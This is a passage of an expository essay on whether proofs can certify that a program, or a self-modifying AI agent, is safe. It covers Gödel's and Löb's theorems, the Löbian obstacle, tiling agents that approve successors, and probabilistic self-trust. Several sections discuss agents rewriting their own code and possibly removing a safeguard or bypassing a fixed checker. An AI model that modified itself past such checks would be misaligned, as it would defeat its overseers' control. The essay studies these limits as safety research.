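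Alice can still correctly tell a colleague that the program is safe, because the program reads only her replies. A certifier cannot keep its verdict private in this way if the program contains an exact copy of it, because the program can compute any answer the certifier would give. The limit applies when the program can obtain the verdict, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from an older argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that people can recognise truths no machine can prove. A standard objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that people can solve some problems that an accurate, trusted system cannot, and say they do not claim that human reasoning is generally superior. Even this narrower claim depends on giving people a premise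 that the system lacks.

### Worst cases and added axioms

The programs in these proofs are contrived, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on them and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also concern worst cases, yet established what is possible. More speculatively, they suggest that programs may well come to call general-purpose AI systems to answer questions about the programs themselves.

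Such calls are plausible, but the proofs also require the program to act against the answer, which is much less common. If a sound certifier rejects *q*, the owner of the files loses nothing, because *q* does no useful work. If someone combined *q* with a real backup program, the owner could remove the search and the delete instruction and get the same backups from a program that is easier to certify. With an unsound certifier, however, a single wrongly accepted certificate can cause *q* to delete a file when it runs.

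Another response is to patch the certifier. Since *q* is safe, the certifier's designer could add *q* to the list of accepted programs, or add an axiom from which the safety of *q* follows. Panigrahy and Sharan answer that the improved system has its own Gödel program. Repeating the patch forever doesn't help either. If a procedure can generate all the patches, a single certifier can run that procedure and try each patch as it appears. Pérez-Acle makes the corresponding point that an infinite collection of rules still defines a confirmable set if a program can list the rules. The combined certifier is sound if the original was, and there is a *q* for it too.

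### A program that prints a proof of its own safety

None of this stops a particular program from proving that it is safe. Suppose the backup program is written in a language where only one instruction deletes files, and where a running program cannot change its own instructions or pass text to the operating system for execution. A program in this language is safe if it contains no delete instruction, and PA can prove that each such program is safe. The proof lists the program's instructions, none of which is a delete instruction, and shows by induction on the number of steps that every instruction the program carries out is on the list.

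These proofs all have the same form, so a short routine can write one for any program text without a delete instruction. The programmer includes this routine in the backup program:

```
obtain the text of this program
write out the PA proof that this text never deletes the original
print the proof
copy the new files to the second disk
```

The recursion theorem supplies the first line, and none of the four lines needs a delete instruction. The routine therefore produces a correct proof, which, unlike the output of `print("I am safe")`, anyone can check with an ordinary proof checker.

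The proof has to mention the delete instruction to state that the program never carries it out. The program must therefore contain a name or number for that instruction as data. A checker that searches the text for the word "delete" would wrongly reject the program, so the checker has to distinguish instructions from quoted text.

A program can print a correct safety proof and still be unsafe. An unsafe program could store the proof above, print it unchanged, and then delete the original. The proof would be valid, but about a different program. The user therefore has to compare the text named in the proof with the code on the computer, character by character, which a machine can do in an instant.

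The routine covers only programs without a delete instruction. A programmer could extend it to programs where the instruction sits behind a condition that provably never holds, and then to further classes, but no version of it produces a correct proof for every safe program. If V accepts exactly the correct PA proofs that a program is safe, then *q* searches for a PA proof that *q* never deletes the original. If *q* found one, it would delete the original. PA can prove the result of any finite run, so it would then prove both that *q* deletes the original and that it never does. So if PA is consistent, *q* is safe and PA has no proof of it. Unlike the proof that the backup program prints, this argument for the safety of *q* assumes that PA is consistent.

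## When the proof relies on its own logic: Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The argument that *q* is safe assumes that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA, and it follows from what we have just seen. PA can prove the conditional "if PA is consistent, then *q* never deletes the original", so if it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove that *q* is safe. But PA, if it is consistent, has no proof that *q* is safe.

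The third check on a safety claim is whether the proof behind it assumes that whatever its theory proves is true. Many proofs don't assume this. For example, the proof that the backup program prints about itself goes through the program's instructions and never mentions provability. But suppose another backup program sends a command to the disk only after finding a PA proof that the command leaves the original in place. Its designer argues that the program never deletes the original because it carries out only commands that PA proves safe. This argument needs the step from "PA proves that this command is safe" to "this command is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that step for a given command only if it can prove that the command is safe.

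### How a theory describes its own proofs

The sentences of PA are about numbers. To describe proofs in PA, logicians assign a code number to every sentence and every proof. Given two numbers, a program can check whether the first encodes a proof of the sentence encoded by the second, and PA can prove the right answer for each pair. The *provability predicate* is the formula "some number is the code of a proof of sentence number *y*". Applied to the code of a sentence A, it gives the sentence "A is provable", which logicians abbreviate as □A. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warn that the abbreviation is slightly misleading, because □A contains the code number of A, not A itself.

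If A has a proof, PA can check it and so prove □A. If A has no proof, PA may be unable to prove that there is none, because that means ruling out infinitely many numbers.

In this notation, the sentence expressing the consistency of PA is ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not" and ⊥ is a false sentence such as 0 = 1. The soundness statement for a sentence A is □A → A, where the arrow means "if … then". No single sentence in the language of PA can express that everything PA proves is true, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that language has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences. A single sentence can still cover every soundness statement of one form, as in "for every *n*, if PA proves that command *n* is safe, then command *n* is safe".

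### The derivability conditions

The proofs of both theorems use three facts about the provability predicate, which logicians call the *derivability conditions*. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb’s Theorem in Coq*, gives them descriptive names:

- *Necessitation*: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- *Distributivity*: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *Internal necessitation*: PA proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because a proof of A has a code number, which PA can check in finitely many steps. Distributivity holds because writing a proof of A → B, then a proof of A, and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA can describe this operation on code numbers. Internal necessitation holds because PA can carry out the argument for necessitation. Writing this out takes about a dozen pages, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more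 complicated set of conditions in 1939, and Löb introduced this simpler set in 1955.

Necessitation is a rule about what PA proves. Readers can easily mistake it for the sentence A → □A, which is false for some A. For example, if PA is consistent, "*q* is safe" is true but has no proof in PA.

A predicate can pick out exactly the provable sentences and still fail these conditions. J. Barkley Rosser constructed one in 1936. In Rosser's sense, a sentence is provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number proves its negation. If PA is consistent, these are exactly the sentences provable in the ordinary sense. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code number *k*, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its code number were smaller than *k*, and PA can check that none of those finitely many numbers codes such a proof.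 This does not rule out a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number. If a supplier reports that a system has proved its own consistency, the buyer should therefore ask exactly which sentence it proved.

### Löb's theorem

The sentence "*q* is safe" is true exactly when PA has no proof of it. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a sentence H is provable if PA proves it equivalent to □H. Georg Kreisel showed in 1953 that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable whenever the provability predicate meets the derivability conditions. His paper also contains a more general theorem, which he credited to an anonymous referee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the referee was Henkin.

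> If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The converse is trivial, because if PA proves A, it also proves every implication that ends in A, including □A → A. PA therefore proves the soundness statements of exactly those sentences that it proves. This answers Henkin's question, since PA proves □H → H and so proves H. Löb's theorem holds for any theory that includes PA and has a mechanical test for its axioms, if □ stands for provability in that theory.

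The Goldbach program deletes the original if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves the Goldbach program safe, then it is safe" only if PA can also prove the conjecture, even though the statement leaves open whether the program is safe. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), which extends the theorem to proofs of limited length, makes the same point with another unsolved problem, the Riemann hypothesis. If a theory proves "if this theory proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then it also proves the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

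### The proof

The proof uses a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → A, which means "if this sentence is provable, then A". The *diagonal lemma*, which does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs, guarantees that S exists. Let F(*x*) be the formula "if sentence number *x* is provable, then A". Let the *diagonal* of a formula be the sentence we get by replacing its variable with the formula's own code number. Let G(*x*) be the formula "F holds of the code number of the diagonal of formula number *x*", and let S be the diagonal of G. Then S is the statement that F holds of the code number of G's diagonal, which is S itself. PA can verify this, so it proves that S is equivalent to □S → A.

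The rest of the proof takes twelve lines. The double arrow means "if and only if".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → A) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | Line 2, necessitation |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | Line 3, distributivity |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Line 4, distributivity |
| 6 | □S → □□S | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □S → □A | Lines 5 and 6 |
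| 8 | □A → A | Assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | □S → A | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | Line 10, necessitation |
| 12 | A | Lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines show, without using the assumption, that if S is provable, so is A. The assumption in line 8 then takes us from "A is provable" to A, which gives "if S is provable, then A". This is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. It follows that S is provable, and therefore A. The proof does not depend on the content of A or on whether A is true.

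*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this proof to Curry's paradox, which seems to show that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then both the conditional and its first half are true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what S says. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. PA avoids the paradox because it has no formula for truth. It has a formula for provability, but it cannot in general prove "if A is provable, then A". If PA could prove this for a particular A, as in line 8, the paradoxical argument would become a valid proof of A.

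### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let A be the false sentence ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ ("if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥") is logically equivalent to "⊥ is not provable", which expresses PA's consistency. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A but does not prove A. Then adding ¬A to PA as an axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove A, because it contains ¬A and PA proves □A → A. It also proves that if PA does not prove A, then adding ¬A to PA is consistent. So the enlarged theory is consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

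### An agent that acts on proofs

Before carrying out command *n*, the backup program described earlier looks for a proof of Safe(*n*), the sentence "command *n* leaves the original in place". It carries out the command if it finds a proof in a theory T, which includes PA and describes what the commands do. The designer would like T to prove that every command T proves safe is safe. In symbols, this is □Safe(*n*) → Safe(*n*) for every *n*, where □ now means provability in T.

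Let *d* be the command that deletes the original. The assurance covers every command, so T proves □Safe(*d*) → Safe(*d*). By Löb's theorem, T proves Safe(*d*). If the program considers *d*, it finds this proof and deletes the file. The same argument shows that T proves every other command safe, including the harmful ones. T can also derive what *d* does and so proves that *d* is not safe, which makes T inconsistent.

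A consistent T cannot prove even a much weaker assurance, such as "T has no proof that deleting the original is safe". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this sentence implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. The sentence is still true if T is consistent, because T already proves that the deletion is unsafe.

The program can be safe without either assurance. If T proves Safe(*n*) only when Safe(*n*) is true, the program never carries out a harmful command. The owner can accept this argument, but T cannot prove its premise. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory cannot prove in that theory that such proofs are reliable. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*, and it also arises when an agent must decide whether to trust later versions of itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart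 Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Accepting "it is provable" as a reason to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the practical consequences for such an agent, mostly adapting cases from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In one, the agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved a command safe. Even if the agent can prove that the assistant works correctly, it can conclude only that a proof exists, not that the command is safe. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, although the result is certain in advance. In another, the agent has a short proof that a safety proof exists, but that safety proof is too long for any computer to write out.

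Weaver notes that the programmer can deal with both cases by letting the agent act on a proof of □A whenever it may act on a proof of A. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because T still doesn't prove □A → A. The programmer has decided to trust T and has built that decision into the agent.

The new rule requires more than the consistency of T. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. But the enlarged theory proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore of every sentence, including Safe(*d*). The enlarged theory has no proof of Safe(*d*) itself, so an agent following the old rule would not delete the original. Under the new rule, the agent would delete it because the theory falsely proves that a proof of Safe(*d*) exists. Anyone who adopts the new rule therefore needs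 to know that T never proves such false claims about what is provable.

The new rule also does not cover every case in which the agent seems entitled to act. Suppose the agent has proved that, for every night *n*, there is a proof that the run on night *n* is safe. T may still not allow it to conclude that every night's run is safe. Weaver's general argument uses the sentences "*n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that each of these sentences is provable, because if *n* is not the code of such a proof, a finite check establishes this, and if it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything. A theory that could always conclude from this that all the sentences are true would prove its own consistency.

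The agent may also have proved "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Both halves support acting, but neither rule lets the agent act. Weaver considers ignoring every occurrence of "is provable" when deciding whether a sentence permits an action, and shows that this fails. PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Removing "is provable" leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

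### A theory's proof of its own consistency

A theory's proof of its own consistency gives no reason to think that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. Similarly, a program that prints "I am safe" gives no reason to think that it is safe. This argument doesn't depend on Gödel's second theorem. If that theorem applies to the theory, the proof shows that the theory is inconsistent, and the owner of the files should stop relying on any safety proof in it.

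Gödel's second theorem is more important for what it implies about proofs in other theories. Hilbert had hoped to justify the strong theories used in mathematics by proving their consistency in a much weaker theory that nobody doubted. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is one such strong theory, and it proves everything that PA proves, once translated into the language of sets. So if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, PA cannot prove ZFC's consistency either. A simple checker can verify that each step of a safety proof follows the rules, even when the proof uses strong axioms. But this does not show that the axioms are consistent, and a weaker theory cannot prove that they are.

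### What Löb's theorem permits

The theorem does not prevent a program from proving particular facts about its own code. Critch notes that anyone can already give a theorem prover its own source code and use it to search for proofs about that code. The backup program's printed proof about itself is an example. Its last line is "this program never deletes the original", not "PA proves that this program never deletes the original". A user who trusts PA can accept this conclusion without a proof in PA that PA is sound.

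A theory can also be sound without proving its own soundness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* makes this point about PA, whose theorems are all true of the natural numbers. Every soundness statement for PA is therefore true, including those that PA cannot prove. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that anyone who is certain that a list of axioms is correct is also certain that the axioms are consistent, and so has a mathematical insight that cannot be derived from them.

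A different theory can prove the consistency of a theory that cannot prove its own. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) in 1936 by assuming induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even mathematicians with strict standards about what a proof may assume can accept this kind of induction. The set theory ZFC also proves that PA is consistent.

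Such a proof moves the question of trust to the theory used in the proof. If we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the new theory proves the consistency of ZFC but not its own. We can then add an axiom that the new theory is consistent, and keep repeating this step. Even if we combine the axioms from infinitely many steps, the resulting theory cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who doubts ZFC has no reason to be reassured by a proof in a theory that contains all of ZFC's axioms and more.

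The backup program's trusted base therefore includes the theory behind its safety proof. Trusting PA adds little risk in practice, because faults in the checker or in the description of the disk are far more likely than an inconsistency in PA. If the proof uses an unusual axiom, especially one stating that the agent's own proofs are reliable, the owner needs a separate reason to believe the axiom.

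### Comparison with Rice's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs, while Rice's theorem concerns what an algorithm can decide about programs, whether or not the algorithm uses proofs.

| | Rice's theorem | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What is impossible? | A procedure that decides a nontrivial semantic property for all programs | A proof in T of □A → A when T does not prove A |
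| Does it limit what we can establish about one fixed program? | No | Yes, if the argument uses the soundness of T |
| Does restricting the class of programs help? | Sometimes | No |
| Does a stronger theory help? | No | It can prove the soundness statements of the weaker theory, but not all of its own |

Accepting only programs in a restricted language can make their safety decidable, but it doesn't help PA prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove PA consistent and more programs safe. But a procedure can still search through all its proofs, so the theory either fails to prove some safe programs safe or proves some unsafe ones safe.

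The word "undecidable" has two meanings, which makes the two theorems easy to confuse. A sentence is undecidable *in a theory* if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. A set is undecidable if no procedure correctly determines membership for every item. The consistency of PA is undecidable in PA, but it is a single yes-or-no question, so some procedure answers it correctly. The same is true of the safety of a single program.

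The two meanings are connected. If PA correctly proved or refuted "*p* is safe" for every program *p*, a procedure could decide safety by searching PA's proofs for the answer. No such procedure exists, so PA must fail to settle some of these sentences correctly. This argument does not show that PA can't prove its own consistency; we need Gödel's second theorem for that.

The backup program's printed proof shows that a program can prove some things about itself, although people sometimes cite Löb's theorem to argue that it can't prove any. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether a theory is sound, so it doesn't support the argument, which others make, that an agent cannot trust its own proofs.

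Engineers routinely prove ordinary software correct, and an agent can avoid actions for which it finds no proof. Both points are good replies to the claim that Rice's theorem makes verification impossible. They do not address the Löbian obstacle, because an agent may have a proof for every action it takes and still be unable to prove that its proofs are reliable.

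## When the claim covers later versions of the program

A certificate covers one program text. If the backup program can install updates that it writes itself, a certificate for the first version does not cover the second. The owner needs a claim about every later version, including those not yet written. The program must then check each new version before installing it. If the new version also acts on proofs, Löb's theorem limits what the current version can prove about it.

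Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, whose abstract appears in the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call agents *tiling* if their decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, also applies the term to sets of properties, which tile if their presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will remove them.

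### Why version 1 cannot approve version 2

Let version 1 be the backup program that carries out command *n* only after finding a proof in T of Safe(*n*), which states that the command leaves the original in place. Installing version 2 is one of these commands, and it is safe only if version 2 never deletes the original. Version 2 follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Version 1 can read version 2's code and prove:

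> For every *n*, if version 2 carries out command *n*, then T proves Safe(*n*).

Before installing version 2, it needs a proof of something else:

> For every *n*, if version 2 carries out command *n*, then Safe(*n*).

The step from the first sentence to the second requires the soundness statement □Safe(*n*) → Safe(*n*) for every command that version 2 might carry out. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this statement for the command that deletes the original. Unless version 1 can rule out that command in some other way, it must reject version 2, even if version 2 is an exact copy of version 1.

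Version 1 could avoid the problem by working out every command version 2 will ever give and proving each one safe. But version 2 would then be of little use, since version 1 would already have done its work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do, a requirement they call the *Vingean principle*. Version 1 may verify that version 2 acts only on valid proofs, but it may not rely on a list of version 2's future commands.

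The same difficulty affects the *Gödel machine*, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code once its proof searcher has justified the rewrite. If the rewrite changes the proof searcher itself, the machine must show that later rewrites will also be useful. The natural argument is that the new searcher will approve only useful rewrites, but this assumes that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

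Trying to fix the rule for accepting a command by loosening it can make the rule accept every command. Suppose a command is *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition accepts every command, although it seems to lead back to safety eventually. T proves "if T proves that this command is acceptable, then it is acceptable", because that is part of the definition. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the command is acceptable, even if the command deletes the original.

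The forum post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) studies a simple version of the problem, in which a program accepts successors that it can prove safe but fails to prove itself safe. The post then restores self-trust with a small change.

### A descending chain of theories

A theory can prove the soundness statements of a weaker theory, so each version could use a weaker theory than the one before. Let PA₁ be PA together with all the soundness statements for PA, and let PA₂ be PA₁ together with all the soundness statements for PA₁. Three generations then look like this:

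| Version | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| 2 | PA₁ | PA |
| 3 | PA | Only parts of PA |

Version 1 reasons in PA₂, which contains the soundness statements for PA₁. It proves that version 2 acts only on proofs in PA₁, so it can conclude that those actions are safe. Version 2 approves version 3, which reasons in PA, in the same way. Version 3 has no soundness statements for PA, so it cannot approve a copy of itself.

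A longer chain only postpones this. Someone could start with a theory that contains PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on, together with the soundness statements for each. Version 1 could then choose a successor that uses any theory in the list, such as PA₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but only finitely many approvals could follow. Logicians can continue the list beyond all the finite numbers using *ordinals*, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends after finitely many steps.

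Later versions can also prove less mathematics. In a *Goodstein sequence*, a number grows enormously under a certain rule before it falls to 0. PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement that this happens for every starting number. PA₁ can, because it can infer that each case is true from the fact that PA proves each case. Version 2 could therefore approve an update that relies on the general statement, while version 3 would have to reject it.

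### Keeping the same strength in every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions in which the chain never ends. The first uses an infinite list of theories U₁, U₂, U₃, …, all at least as strong as PA, with version *n* acting on proofs in U*ₙ*. If each theory simply contained the soundness statements of the next, they would all be inconsistent, because raising every index by one would turn a proof in U₁ into a proof in U₂, and U₁ would therefore prove its own soundness.

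The construction blocks this by including the soundness statements of the next theory in U*ₙ* only in the form "if *n* is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZFC, then…". Version *n* can check this condition for the number *n* in finitely many steps, and so approve its successor. But it cannot shift all the indices at once, because it would have to prove that the condition holds for every number, which would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

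The drawback is that U₁ proves a false theorem, that ZFC contains a contradiction. This follows because U₁ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every number. Whether this matters depends on the claim being proved about the program. If a program deletes the original, PA can prove that it does, so a consistent theory that includes PA never proves that an unsafe program is safe. But such a theory can prove that something will happen when it never does. For example, suppose a backup program answers restore requests only after finding a contradiction in ZFC. U₁ proves that the program answers every request, but if ZFC is consistent, it never answers any.

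The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses one theory for all versions. It adds a symbol *k* that stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each sentence: if *k* is greater than 0 and the theory proves the sentence, then the sentence is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. Each version carries out a command only if it can prove that the original will survive the next *k* steps. Version 1 can therefore prove that version 2 has such proofs, and so that the original will survive *k* − 1 steps after version 2 takes over. The handover takes one step, making *k* in total, so version 1 may install version 2.

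This works for any number of generations because *k* never decreases. The theory is true whatever natural number *k* stands for. Someone outside the system who accepts this can conclude that the original survives for any number of steps, and so forever. The versions themselves can prove only that it survives for *k* steps, and it is unclear what *k* should mean to an agent that reasons this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer both constructions as evidence that agents can tile, not as designs for real ones.

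### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's rule lets an agent treat a proof of □A like a proof of A. It leaves unresolved what the agent may do with a proof that each night's run is provably safe, or with a proof of "A is true or A is provable". Weaver deals with both cases by adding a predicate, "is assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification.

The axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. They also state that "every *n* has the property" is assertible exactly when each individual case is. A further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, by following a proof line by line, that everything it proves is assertible. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because "assertible" does not imply "true". An agent may act on A whenever it has proved that A is assertible, and this rule covers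 both unresolved cases.

The system must use *intuitionistic* logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. If it made that assumption, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would lead it to prove that a contradiction is assertible. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. If the arithmetic is consistent but not sound, the system may prove "0 = 1 is assertible". The axioms would hold even if every sentence were assertible. A proof of assertibility is therefore only as trustworthy as the claim that the arithmetic is sound, which someone outside the system has to judge.

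Weaver says that approving a successor is harder than accepting a single result from an assistant, because the first agent must endorse every judgement the second might make. One solution is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver counts repetitions of "it is assertible that". Agent 1 may act if it can prove the statement "the action leads to the goal" with κ₁ repetitions in front of it. Agent 2 needs κ₂ repetitions, and so on, with each agent needing one more than its successor. When agent 1 reasons about agent 2's proofs, it adds one repetition to κ₂, which gives the κ₁ it needs.

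A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't decrease by one forever, so the κs have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, calls the system "admittedly nonstandard", and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed. Weaver also assumes without proof that the earlier results still hold once the κs are part of the system.

### Giving up introspection

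Löb's theorem needs the derivability conditions, so another approach is to drop one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. Most of these logics include *positive introspection*, which means that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. This plays the role of internal necessitation. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics become inconsistent when an agent can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics without positive introspection. In one of them, an agent that believes A does not also believe that it fails to know A.

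This change is not enough for knowledge. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Let R be the sentence "the agent does not know R". If the agent knew R, then R would be true, so the agent would not know it. So the logic proves that the agent does not know R, which is R itself. By the rule, the agent then knows R, a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's counterexamples show that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms alone. But the counterexamples do not include self-referential sentences, which Ahrenbach says a logic for humanlike agents must allow.

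The approach also does not apply to agents that act on proofs. A designer can decide that an agent will not always be aware of its own beliefs, but internal necessitation holds for provability in T regardless. Ahrenbach does not claim any result about successors.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a coherent assignment can satisfy a *reflection principle*. Under this principle, if the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the assignment gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of A lies strictly between *a* and *b*".

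The principle leaves out exact values, so self-reference doesn't lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is less than 1". If the probability of L were less than 1, the principle would give probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself. So L has probability 1. The assignment also gives probability 1 to "the probability of L is greater than 0.999", and likewise for every other fraction below 1, but not to "the probability of L is exactly 1", which would contradict L. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Demski and colleagues note that the framework is not computationally feasible, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no design for an agent that uses it.

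*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it calculates. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which must not allow any trader with an efficient strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust, in which the procedure can rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. Its present probability for a sentence A, conditional on its later probability for A being above *p*, is approximately *p* or higher.

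This trust covers later stages of the same procedure, not a successor with different code. It also holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything, so the owner of the files cannot use the theorem to tell whether tonight's probabilities are already good enough.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose *heuristic estimators*, which take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and return an estimate. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them, and it revises its estimate when given a better argument. An agent could use such estimates to judge a successor it has not proved safe. But no known estimator meets all the conditions the paper lists as desirable, and the main open problem is whether an estimator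 can accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues ask whether version 1 would prefer to modify version 2, rather than whether it can prove version 2 safe. They say an agent *trusts* a later version if it would not prefer to modify that version. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

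The main theorem concerns self-modifications that each fix one later choice. It assumes that the world responds to what the agent does, not to how it decides. Fixing a later choice is then worth exactly as much as making it when the time comes. The agent knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, so fixing the choice in advance gains nothing. This meets the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know only how its later self will choose, not what it will choose.

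Another assumption, which is very strong, is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem shows only that the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, so it might still do so when the alternatives are equally good. The result does not depend on what the agent values, so it applies equally to an agent that values deleting files.

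*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess assumption. If the agent underestimates the later choice by at most ε, the advantage it sees in modifying itself is also at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the *average* of this error tends to zero, given further assumptions. The average can tend to zero even if large errors never stop, as long as they become rarer. The agent could still make a serious mistake in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and any one of these could permanently remove a safeguard. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never observes all the consequences.

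### Does the obstacle matter?

People trust PA without a proof in PA that it is sound. The backup program could likewise believe, outside T, that T is reliable, but whether this helps depends on how it uses the belief. Suppose each version may act when T proves "if T is consistent, then this command is safe". This is the same as acting on proofs in T with the consistency of T as an extra axiom, so the belief is now part of the theory in which the program reasons. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, a version would need to prove this enlarged theory consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it can't.

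The objection succeeds if only the owner holds the belief and the program follows a fixed rule. Suppose every disk command must pass through a checker that requires a proof of Safe(*n*) in T, and no version can alter or bypass the checker. T can then prove, by induction on the number of steps, that every disk command any version carries out has such a proof. T can therefore also prove that if T is consistent, no version ever deletes the original, because a deletion would mean that T proved both that the command was safe and that it was not. One certificate then covers all versions, with the owner assuming that T is consistent.

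However, no version can then improve the checker or adopt a stronger theory. Weaver likewise mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Such limits hardly matter for a backup program. They matter more for a system meant to improve its own methods of reasoning, the case for which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff developed tiling agents. The obstacle is therefore serious for unrestricted self-improvement, but many other systems can easily avoid it.

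A different objection is that trust does not require proof. Engineers rely on testing, and Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from being 99.9% confident in its successor. This is a good reply to the claim that no agent can reasonably trust another. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

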